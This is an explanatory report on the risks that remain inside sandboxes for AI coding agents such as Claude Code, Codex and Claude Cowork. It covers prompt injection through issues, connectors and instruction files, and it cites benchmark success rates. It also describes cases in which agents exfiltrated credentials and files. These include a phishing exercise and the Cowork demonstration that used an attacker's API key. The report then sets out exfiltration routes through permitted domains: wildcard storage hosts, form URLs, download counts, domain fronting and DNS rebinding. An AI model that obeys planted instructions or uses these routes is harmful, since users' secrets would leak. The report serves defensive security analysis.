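# Residual risks of AI coding agent sandboxes and how organisations record and accept them

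## What a coding agent sandbox controls and what it leaves open

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is software in which a language model reads a project, edits its files and runs commands over many steps to finish a task a person has set. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it gathers the text the model reads and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and calls this program the harness; this section uses "agent program". The paper found that the protections in these programs vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about a hundred lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox for each of three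 operating systems.

A sandbox is a set of limits on what the agent's commands can read, write and connect to. The operating system, a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel) or a virtual machine (which has its own kernel) can enforce these limits. Without a sandbox, a command that the agent starts has all the rights of the developer who launched the agent. Anthropic states in its Claude Code manual that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but "does not eliminate risk".

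Risk management distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any controls are applied, from residual risk, which remains after them. For a coding agent, inherent risk combines the chance that the agent errs or an attacker subverts it with the damage it could then do using a developer's full access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also splits risk into likelihood and damage, and calls the most damage an agent could do its blast radius.

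Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. A sandbox mostly reduces the damage an agent can do, because it puts files and servers out of reach, while a better-trained model or an attentive reviewer mostly reduces the likelihood of damage. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to carry a residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The risk owner is the named person accountable for the risk and that decision. If a team switches on an agent with its default settings and records no decision, it carries the same residual risk, but nobody has accepted it.

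### One step of the agent loop

When a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the agent program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at that step and does not yet include the test itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains for Codex: instructions for the model, definitions of the tools it may use, a description of the sandbox and the folders it can write to, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current folder, and last the developer's request.

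The agent program then sends the context to the model, usually through an internet request to the model provider, the company whose servers run the model. The model replies with either a final message to the developer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite". A tool is a specific action that the program can perform, and the University of Vermont stresses in its guide to Claude Code that the model touches the machine only by requesting one. If the rules allow the call, the agent program carries it out and appends the output to the context. It then sends the whole context back to the model, including the error messages from the test run and any source lines they quote.

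This continues until the model stops calling tools, and one request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole history with each request to the model, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If a command prints a password early in a session, Codex therefore sends it to the provider again with the requests that follow. The context also mixes instructions and data in one stream of text, and models do not reliably distinguish them. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the context that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

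### Where the controls act on the loop

Most of the controls apply between the model's proposal of an action and the end of that action. The earliest is the approval gate, where a person or a reviewing model must agree before an action runs. In manual mode, Claude Code can read files without approval but needs the developer's approval to edit a file or run most commands. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a separate classifier model reviews actions instead and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it reviews only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox, and actions that stay inside the sandbox run without a further check.

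The sandbox therefore also determines how many actions reach the approval gate. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. OpenAI applies the same principle to its internal use of Codex, where everyday low-risk actions go ahead inside a bounded environment and riskier ones stop for review. This arrangement is sensible, but it shifts the burden of proof to the people who set the boundary, because they approve all the actions it allows in advance and as a group.

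Once a command starts, the file limits apply. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system launches the command with reduced permissions, which every process it starts inherits. The default limits are much tighter on writing than on reading. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, except for certain settings files that it could use to give itself more access. Anthropic warns in the sandbox chapter of the manual that the command can read almost the whole disk, including files of passwords and keys unless somebody has blocked access to them.

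Sandboxes usually limit network access with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuse any other destination or send it for approval. Allowlists of commands work the same way. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in an isolated network compartment, and their only way out is through a proxy, a relay program on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks only the hostname of each connection against the list. If the host is not listed, the request goes to the approval gate or, under a strict setting, the proxy refuses it. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that domain rules "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy".

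These controls apply to shell commands, which are only one of the ways an agent acts. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules, which the agent program checks before each call. A sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool from opening it. Connectors, which are tools that link the agent to outside systems such as issue trackers or databases, are also outside the sandbox. They are often servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Claude Code, a connector on the developer's machine runs with the developer's full access, and Bolin notes that MCP servers in Codex have to enforce their own guardrails. An organisation can confine the file tools and local connectors by running the entire agent program in a container or virtual machine.

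Teams also write rules into a project's instruction file, for example that the agent must never touch a certain folder. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks a rule in this file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as an operating-system boundary. The ranking is right because the instruction file is only text in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

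The other stages of the loop have fewer controls. Deny rules keep chosen files out of the context, and in Claude Code a proxy can inspect what a tool returns before it reaches the model. No sandbox setting controls the transfer of context to the model. Prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another configured provider "with or without a sandbox", according to Anthropic's manual.

### Four reference configurations

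Products offer dozens of settings, but most deployments resemble one of four set-ups. The names below are for comparison and do not match any vendor's setting names.

| Configuration | Where commands run | What they can read | What they can write | What they can reach | Where the context goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The developer's computer | Most of the disk, except denied paths | The project folder and temporary files | Nothing | The model provider |
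| Allowlisted | The developer's computer | Most of the disk, except denied paths | The project folder and temporary files | Listed domains, and others after approval | The model provider |
| Cloud | A temporary machine run by a vendor | A copy of the repository and whatever set-up installed | That machine, and the repository through limited credentials | Package sources during set-up, then nothing or a short list | The model provider |
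| Self-hosted | A machine inside the organisation's network | The project and whatever else administrators provide | The project folder and temporary files | Internal servers only | The organisation's own model server |

The offline configuration is close to the default for Codex on a laptop, but stricter because the team has switched off web search and uses no connectors to outside services. By default, Codex blocks commands from accessing the network but leaves web search on, using an index of pages OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hostile live pages, but still advises treating the results as untrusted. In the offline configuration, the developer approves any command that needs to run outside the sandbox.

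In the allowlisted configuration, commands can fetch packages from or push code to a few chosen hosts, and a person or a reviewing model decides whether to allow any other host. The team may also have approved some connectors. Many teams will use this configuration because software projects depend on downloaded libraries, and an agent that cannot install them soon gets stuck.

Vendors build the cloud configuration in different ways. Codex's cloud service installs what the project needs during a set-up phase with network access, then deletes any configured secrets before the agent starts work, which is offline by default. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine behind a proxy with a default allowlist, and a second proxy keeps the developer's GitHub token outside the sandbox. Neither service gives the agent access to the developer's own disk. In the reference version, a person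 reviews the finished change but does not approve individual commands.

In the self-hosted configuration, the model runs on the organisation's own servers instead of a provider's. This is technically possible with existing agents. Codex, for example, can send its requests to any address that implements the same interface, as Bolin explains. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends self-hosted or air-gapped tools for classified, regulated or highly sensitive code in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. Anthropic uses the term "self-hosted environment" for an option in which the customer supplies the machines for a cloud session, which does not by itself move the model onto the customer's own servers.

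"Offline" needs even more care, because the commands have no network but the agent program stays online to consult the model. Wiesen describes how the engineers deliberately built this split into the Windows version. A firewall rule against the Codex program would have blocked the agent program itself and missed the Git and Python processes it starts. Instead, they had Codex create a separate Windows user account, set the firewall to block all outbound traffic from that account, and ran the commands under it. The agent program continued to run as the real user with its connection intact. A command under the blocked account can still open a file and print it, and the agent program will send the printed text to the provider with its next request. Sending code to the provider is different from sending it to an attacker, but a manager would be wrong to read "no network access" as "our code stays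 on the laptop".

### The argument from necessary channels

The offline case is an example of a general problem. For a coding agent to be useful, it must read something, a model must process what it reads, and someone must use the work it hands over. Each of these needs a channel through the sandbox boundary, and closing any one channel removes its risk but also makes the agent useless.

Anyone who can write what the agent reads can use the reading channel. Even in the offline configuration, that includes whoever wrote the libraries already in the project folder. The processing channel sends the agent's context to whoever operates the model. Self-hosting changes who that is, which is valuable to many organisations, but a server still receives the context and some administrators can still access it. The third channel carries the agent's work out of the sandbox when a colleague merges the change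 or a build server runs it. OpenAI advises treating writes to scripts and build steps as sensitive because other tools or users may later execute those files outside the original sandbox. A single attack can also use more than one channel. A hidden instruction in a library's documentation could steer the model into writing a subtly weak login check, which a developer then merges, without any command touching the network or a forbidden file.

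Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, tried to narrow the channels until they no longer mattered for a single fluid-flow simulation program. Some of its files held confidential models of materials and reactions, which the compiler had to read to build the program but the agent was not supposed to see. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox could not enforce this because none of them can distinguish which program is reading a file. A separate user account could hold the files, run the build and return a filtered reply. But the reason for using the agent was that it could correct its own mistakes, and it can't do that if the reply gives only pass or fail. A reply that includes the compiler's error message may quote a line of a protected file. Roy accepted a bounded disclosure in which the agent sees ordinary compiler messages but never the whole file.

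This is good evidence for a trade-off, though it comes from one deployment and from the position of a user who cannot change the operating system. The argument that a channel must exist does not establish how much harm can pass through it. An agent that reads only code its own team wrote has a much narrower reading channel than one that reads public bug reports, and a careful reviewer can stop a bad change before anyone runs it. The argument also does not cover risks that come from elsewhere, such as a fault in the sandbox or an allowlist with too many entries. The following sections check case by case whether each risk remains in all four configurations, beginning with what the agent reads.

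## Prompt injection through the content an agent reads

A coding agent reads the developer's request, which may be only one sentence long, along with source files, error messages, library documentation and comments by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in such text for the agent to read later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this the primary threat to coding agents and lists the usual places where such instructions appear: repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), a project's change history, instruction files and responses from MCP servers.

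### From hostile text to the next action

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to fix a bug reported in a public GitHub issue. The agent program fetches the issue and adds its text to the model's context. The text looks like an ordinary bug report but includes instructions to run a short script and post the output. Running a script is a normal step in reproducing a bug, and the model requests the command. The agent program runs it, and the script sends the description of the project's latest change to an attacker's server.

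The attacker needs only the right to post a bug report, without a software flaw or access to the developer's machine, and the command runs with whatever access the agent has. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the same kind of attack on users of Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, where hidden text could lead an agent to access sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

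The carriers differ mainly in who can write to them. Anybody can file an issue on a public project, but only someone whose change a maintainer accepts can alter the main copy of its files. Instruction files deserve particular care, because the agent program loads them as standing guidance and the model has every reason to follow them. (An injection that gets an agent to write such a file itself can return in later sessions, which a later section covers.)

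Connectors further increase the number of people who can write text the agent reads. An organisation can review a connector's code, pin its version and scan it for malware, but these checks don't cover the text the connector later fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project description containing malicious instructions into the agent's context. If a connector runs on someone else's server, its operator can also change how it behaves after the organisation has approved it.

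### What an allowlist checks

A hostname check can establish that a page came from GitHub, but not who wrote it. OpenAI's preset list of allowed sites for Codex's cloud service includes github.com, npmjs.com and pypi.org, because software projects download their libraries from them. Members of the public can publish on all three. OpenAI also lets a team restrict the agent to requests that fetch data. This makes it harder to send data out, but the agent can still fetch a hostile page.

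A shorter list of allowed hosts reduces the risk. An agent that can reach only the company's own documentation server reads text from far fewer authors, and an attacker would first have to get something published there. However, the list cannot separate safe pages from malicious ones on a host that the project needs.

Codex's cached web search reduces exposure to prompt injection because the agent never contacts the live site. An attacker therefore can't show one page to human visitors and another to the agent, or change a page once the agent has started a task. But if a page contained hostile text when OpenAI collected it, the cache may contain that text too, perhaps for some time after the site's owner removes it.

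### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals who think prompt injection is a new form of an old, fixable fault.

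Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL may be able to read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

This cure cannot be applied to a language model. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and a token from a bug report is the same kind of input as a token from the developer. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to prioritise its instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder but describes them as an overlay on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two", and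 gives the least credit to lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly.

David C prefers to compare the model with a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and should limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C adds that the task may be a poor use of a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

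The premise that current models have no hard boundary between data and instructions is solid. David C presents the conclusion as a forecast, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. A model without that boundary might still follow planted instructions very rarely, but it cannot by itself guarantee that it never will.

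### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

The software around the model could still provide a guarantee. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* presents CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. David C describes the paper as one of the first major publications on this approach.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request and the available tools, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The second reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and can only return values the program requests, such as a date or an email address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. The interpreter checks those records against security policies before every tool call.

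Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who controls the notes cannot add a step that deletes files, because the first model fixed the steps before the agent opened the notes. The attacker can still supply a false address, and then the user depends on a policy that forbids sending the document there. The guarantee therefore covers which actions happen but not whether the second model's answers are true, so the data in those actions is protected only as far as somebody has written good policies.

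CaMeL was moderately less useful than an undefended system on the tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for the undefended system. Microsoft has a related design, FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, FIDES blocks indirect injection by fixed rules, using information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

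David C also quotes a simpler rule from a social media exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that opened a stranger's bug report to fix the bug would then lose permission to change the code. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes the author's admission that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

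All of these designs are hard to apply to coding, because the agent has to choose its next step from what it has just read. A program written before the error message appears cannot specify which file to change. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025), which David C also cites, considers this case. In its safest version, a separate model converts third-party code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the code's functions, and the coding agent sees only that description. An attacker would struggle to fit an instruction into it, but the agent loses the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on when they use an unfamiliar library. Roy faced much the same choice over compiler messages.

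Existing products offer a looser kind of separation, in which the main agent can send a sub-agent to read a web page and report back structured facts instead of the raw text. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the report more than it would have trusted the page, since hostile text on the page may have influenced the report.

These designs are an answer to the NCSC's argument when a model can plan the task before it reads anything untrusted, and David C recommends work of this kind. In open-ended coding, keeping the guarantee has so far meant losing much of the agent's usefulness. Anthropic's results for coding agents concern a different defence, in which one model reads everything, and training and screening make it less likely to follow a planted instruction.

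### Measured success rates

Anthropic reported in 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate rose to around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text in response to failures. Anthropic had retired the benchmark by July because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum, so it no longer distinguished between them.

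The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked across many models. In its July system card (the test report for a new model), Anthropic reported an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 were 3.1% and 20.0%.

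Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which followed in September, covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. On this larger test, which kept the same name, Opus 5 scored 0.4% and 4.8%, roughly double its July figures. These rates depend on the set of attacks as much as on the model.

Testing against a fixed collection of attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are, because real attackers invent new ones. For coding, Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new one. The September card introduced a stronger version of Shade, which had a much higher success rate. It succeeded on 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios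 at least once. When Anthropic switched on its injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the rate fell to 12.80% of attempts, but Shade still broke 36 scenarios.

All of the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a separate Anthropic classifier flags dangerous cybersecurity content. This happened to about 64% of the requests. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the more aggressive attacks. The result also offers little reassurance to users whose requests go to the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

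### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Opus 4.7, *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 100. Since 0.999^100 is about 0.905, the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed about 9.5% of the time, while Anthropic measured 5–6%. The table makes the same comparison for other results. The figures for Opus 4.5, from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The coding figures for Opus 5 come from the July system card, which used the earlier version of Shade.

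| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Fable 5.1, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, Shade in coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios |

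Rounding may explain some of the gap. A rate of "about 0.1%" could be 0.055%, for which the formula gives 5.4%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also published the raw counts, five successes in 7,124 runs. The more precise rate from those counts, 0.07%, predicts 1.05% after 15 attempts, almost exactly what the benchmark found.

Rounding can't explain the results for Opus 4.5, or for Opus 5 in coding. The likely cause is that the attempts are not independent, because they target the same model in the same scenario, and some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 93 out of 100 scenarios, and succeed once in every 70 attempts in the other seven. The average success rate is 0.1% per attempt, as for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts at each scenario, however, the attacker has broken only 5.3% of them, because further attempts on the 93 strong ones achieve nothing. The formula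 overstates the total whenever scenarios differ like this. But it is not a safe upper limit, because an attacker who studies each failure may do better on the next attempt.

Neither number measures how often real attacks succeed. The coding tests are harsher than ordinary use because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. But an attacker who posts one hostile text in public can reach many agents without trying the same victim twice. If the text works on one reading in a thousand and a thousand agents read it, the attacker can expect one success. To estimate its own risk, a team would also need to know how often its agents meet hostile text, which no benchmark measures, and what its sandbox would let a hijacked agent do. The rates are useful for comparing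 models on the same test, but multiplying one by the number of tasks a team runs would give a figure with no clear meaning.

### When the user supplies the hostile text

All of these tests place the attack in something the agent fetches. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher delivered the attack through an employee instead. The employee received what looked like a normal request from a colleague to run something, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the data out in 24 of those runs.

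The 24 out of 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it. It does not show how many employees would paste it, since the exercise describes only one who did. The rate is far higher than any in the previous tables and benchmarks because the instruction to send the credentials came from the user. Anthropic's model-level defences check for a mismatch between what the user wants and what the agent is about to do, and here there was none. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be too generous to the model, since a careful contractor might well ask why a set-up guide needs a password file sent to an unknown address. That contractor would be judging the action itself, which a check of the user's intent does not do.

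Separating data from instructions, as CaMeL does, would not have helped much either. CaMeL trusts the user's request and builds its plan from it, so the plan would have included the theft. Only a policy that stops credentials from leaving, whoever requests it, would have blocked the theft. Anthropic similarly concluded that the defences that work for its own product are limits on outgoing connections and on which files the agent can open.

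After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The prompt was now hostile content in a place that only employees could write to. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### What remains in each configuration

In the offline configuration, hostile text can still come from the project folder, including its third-party libraries and history, from other readable files on the disk, and from whatever the developer pastes in. With web search and outside connectors switched off, no stranger can reach the agent during a task. A hijacked agent also can't send data directly to the attacker unless the developer approves a command outside the sandbox. An employee who has just pasted in a hostile prompt may well approve one.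 The agent can still change the code, which the sandbox permits because that is the agent's job. NVIDIA explicitly excludes manipulated output from its sandboxing guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

Of the four configurations, the allowlisted one lets the agent read the widest range of outside content. The team has approved the hosts that supply issues, package descriptions and connector results, but not the people who write that content. In the phishing case, the attacker's address would not be on the list, so the request would go to the approval gate. The gate adds little protection if the approver is the employee who pasted the prompt. A setting that refuses unlisted hosts outright would have stopped that transfer, but not one through a listed host, which the next section covers.

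A cloud session starts with a copy of the repository and the libraries downloaded during set-up, so hostile text may already be inside when network access is cut off. The session does not contain the developer's own credential file, which prevents the specific loss seen in the phishing exercise. But nobody approves individual commands, so a person first sees the effect of an injection when reviewing the finished change.

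Self-hosting leaves open most of the ways injected text can reach an agent. Internal servers hold copies of public libraries, customer complaints pasted into tickets, and pages that any employee can edit. Network limits keep the agent from fetching a stranger's page directly, so an outside attacker has to get the text imported first. However, a self-hosted model may be more likely than Claude to follow that text, and the rates above for Claude do not apply to it. In Anthropic's September results, attacks on the most robust model from another developer succeeded in 9.2% of cases within 15 attempts, and attacks on most of the others succeeded in between 24% and 53%. An organisation that moves to its own model to protect its code should therefore test that model against injection before assuming that the overall risk has fallen.

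## Data leaving through permitted network destinations

An attacker who has misled an agent with planted text still has to get the data out. A strict allowlist stops the agent's commands from connecting to the attacker's own server, so the attacker has to receive the data through a host the team has approved. Many approved hosts make this possible because anyone can open an account on them.

### How a filtering proxy decides

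Claude Code sets environment variables that direct sandboxed commands to its proxy, which is their only route to the network. Common tools such as curl and npm use these variables, but most database drivers ignore them and so cannot connect even to a permitted host.

A program opens a secure connection by giving the proxy a hostname and a port number. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If it allows the host, it opens the connection and relays data in both directions. The program and the remote site encrypt this data using TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, so the proxy cannot read the path of the page, whether the request fetches or uploads something, the key or password that identifies the account, or the content.

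The proxy can check which site a command contacts, but not which account receives the data or which of the site's functions the command uses. If one command downloads a library from github.com and another uploads a customer list to a stranger's repository there, the proxy cannot distinguish them, because both use encrypted connections to the same host. Anthropic makes users responsible for listing only domains they trust.

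The list of allowed hosts also tends to grow. When a command needs a new host, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then allows that host in later sessions as well. A developer who chooses this to install one package also approves anything else a command can do at that host.

### The Claude Cowork case

When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, launched in January 2026, it ran commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could open only the folder the user had chosen and connect only to certain domains. One of these was api.anthropic.com, the address of the API that programs use to access Anthropic's models, and Cowork cannot work without it.

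Two days after Claude Cowork launched, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In a short post about the demonstration on 14 January, under the same title, Willison (2026) noted that the list of permitted domains was meant to help protect users against this kind of theft.

In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and ran a command that sent the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage service. The instructions also supplied the attacker's API key, which identifies the account making a request, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork did not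 ask for approval at any point.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, sent customer records out by the same route. The tests show that the route existed, but not that anyone used it against a real customer.

Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and the data had still left. In the same article, it identified the custom proxy as the part that failed and said that the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and other established isolation tools had proved dependable. Both descriptions can be right, because the proxy enforced its rule correctly but the rule allowed too much. A test of whether the proxy blocked unlisted hosts would have passed.

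The weakness was also older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Anthropic's chat product and reported it on 25 October 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025). Anthropic closed the report within an hour, but confirmed five days later that such problems were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. PromptArmor says the flaw was still there when Cowork launched.

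Anthropic could not fix this by removing its own API from the list, so it put a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept and read traffic to that API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the machine because a request that reaches Anthropic's servers looks the same as any other customer's.

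Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant" that permits every function a program can reach at that domain. Permission to contact api.anthropic.com had also let programs upload files to any Anthropic account. A team reviewing a proposed entry should therefore ask what a stranger with an account there could receive, even if the site's owner has a good reputation.

### When an attacker has nowhere to send data

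Six months after the Cowork disclosure, *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) made a much stronger claim for allowlists. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote the article for security chiefs at other companies. It calls limits on outgoing connections the strongest control against prompt injection, because when requests can reach only chosen domains, there is "nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything".

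The Cowork case is a counterexample if the claim covers any list of chosen domains. Anthropic had chosen api.anthropic.com and ran the server itself, but the attacker controlled an account on it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's manual, *Sandboxing*, similarly listed among the sandbox's benefits that a hijacked agent "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers", but warned further down that allowing broad domains could create paths for exfiltration. By October, Anthropic had removed the list of benefits, and the manual described the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

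Clinton's claim holds, but only if no outsider can collect what the agent sends to a listed host or observe its requests there. A package server that the organisation runs for its own staff can meet this condition. A site with public accounts can meet it only if something ties each request to the organisation's own account, as the session token does in Cowork.

The listed host must also not pass data on. If it sends emails or fetches web addresses on request, it can relay data to a destination that the proxy would have refused. The connection must end at the host whose name the proxy checked. All outgoing traffic must pass through the proxy, which Clinton also requires for the agent's execution environment. But connector calls in Cowork take a separate route, so the domain list does not limit them. Clinton recommends a separate allowlist for connectors and human review before any connector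 takes an irreversible action.

A team can check all of this for three or four internal hosts, but it is much harder to do for a vendor's preset list of a hundred or more domains.

### Broad domains

Anthropic switches on such a list by default in new cloud environments for Claude Code. It includes \*.amazonaws.com, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain, along with storage services from Google and Cloudflare and an address that receives logs for the monitoring company Datadog. PromptArmor points out that any Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker, can register storage under amazonaws.com. The wildcard therefore matches destinations that an attacker controls. A team can close this gap by turning the preset off and listing its own storage address in full.

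GitHub access is harder to restrict by hostname because everyone's repositories share the same one. Docker, whose software runs agents in small virtual machines, and Anthropic both warn that allowing github.com may give agents a way to exfiltrate data. Anthropic's cloud service addresses much of this risk with a dedicated GitHub proxy, which refuses API requests for repositories that the user has not attached to the session. Like the Cowork fix, the proxy works because Anthropic built it for one service and it can check what a request is for. Most other sites on the list have no such protection.

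OpenAI's Codex cloud service can restrict commands to requests that fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a request to fetch a page can still carry information in the web address. PromptArmor gives the example of Google Forms, where an address can include the answers to a form, and fetching that address sends the answers to the form's owner.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how data could leak through download counts. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anybody can publish AI models. The site counts downloads, so an attacker who owned some of the files could infer data from which counts went up. With 256 files, one request can convey up to eight bits, enough for a single character of plain text. Stealing a code base this way would be slow,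 but an access key may be only a few dozen characters long and could leak in a few dozen requests.

The flaw affected versions before 2.1.163, and INCIBE rated it medium severity. The sandbox's proxy does not cover this tool, but Anthropic made the same mistake of approving a hostname when it needed to approve particular paths.

### Hostnames, addresses and set-up phases

Even if a team chooses its permitted domains carefully, a program may be able to reach other sites through them. Large hosting networks serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. In a technique called domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site on such a network, then names a different site inside the encrypted request. The proxy checks the outer name, and the network may deliver the request to the inner one. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could use this technique to reach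 unlisted hosts.

Attackers can also use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates hostnames into numerical addresses, to get past the proxy. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a hostname first points it to a public address, which passes the proxy's check, and then switches it to a private one before the connection opens. A command could then reach a server inside the company's network that the rules were not meant to allow.

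Before connecting, Codex looks up each hostname and blocks it if the lookup fails or returns a private address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that this reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but does not eliminate it, because full prevention would require Codex to connect only to the address it had checked. If hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI recommends further controls at a lower network layer, such as a firewall.

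Claude Code added a narrower check in version 2.1.284. It refuses hostnames that resolve only to the developer's own machine or certain other local addresses, including one that cloud servers use to get information about themselves. The check doesn't apply when a corporate proxy looks up the name. In both products, rebinding works only if the attacker controls the DNS records of a permitted hostname. That is unlikely if the rules permit only a short list of well-run sites, but easy if they permit every public host.

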